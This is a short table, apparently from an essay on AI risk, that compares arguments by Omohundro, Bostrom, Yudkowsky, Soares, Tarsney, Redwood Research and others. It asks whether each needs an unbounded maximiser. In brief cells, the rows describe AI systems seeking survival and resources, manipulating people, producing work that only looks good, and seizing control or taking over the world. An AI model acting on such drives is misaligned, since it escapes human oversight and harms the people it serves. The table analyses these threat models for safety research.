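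| Argument for risk | Sense of "optimiser" it needs | Does it survive without unbounded maximisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Bostrom | Goal-directed agent | Partly. The reasons to survive and gain resources remain, but world takeover needs an insatiable goal, a very long-lasting one, or one that the agent can never be sure it has achieved |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Goal-directed agent | Partly. One open-ended preference is enough if taking over is nearly free of risk and no other preference outweighs it |
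| Tarsney | Goal-directed agent that maximises expected utility | Yes. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, but an agent with good prospects will risk little for power |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* | Goal-directed agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes | Yes. The true reward is bounded and the proxy has a highest score, but the agent must still maximise |
| Redwood Research: work that only looks good | Goal-directed agent with a modest aim, or just a training algorithm that rewards appearances | Yes |
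| Redwood Research: changing motives | Goal-directed agent whose aim is modest at first | Yes at the start, though the motive that spreads may be open-ended |
| Redwood Research: manipulation | Goal-directed agent with a modest aim | Yes, but some other person or AI must be ambitious |
| Redwood Research: seizing control | Goal-directed agent that values better odds of a modest reward | Yes |
| Sienicki and Sienicki: misuse, organisational failure and gradual disempowerment | None | Yes |
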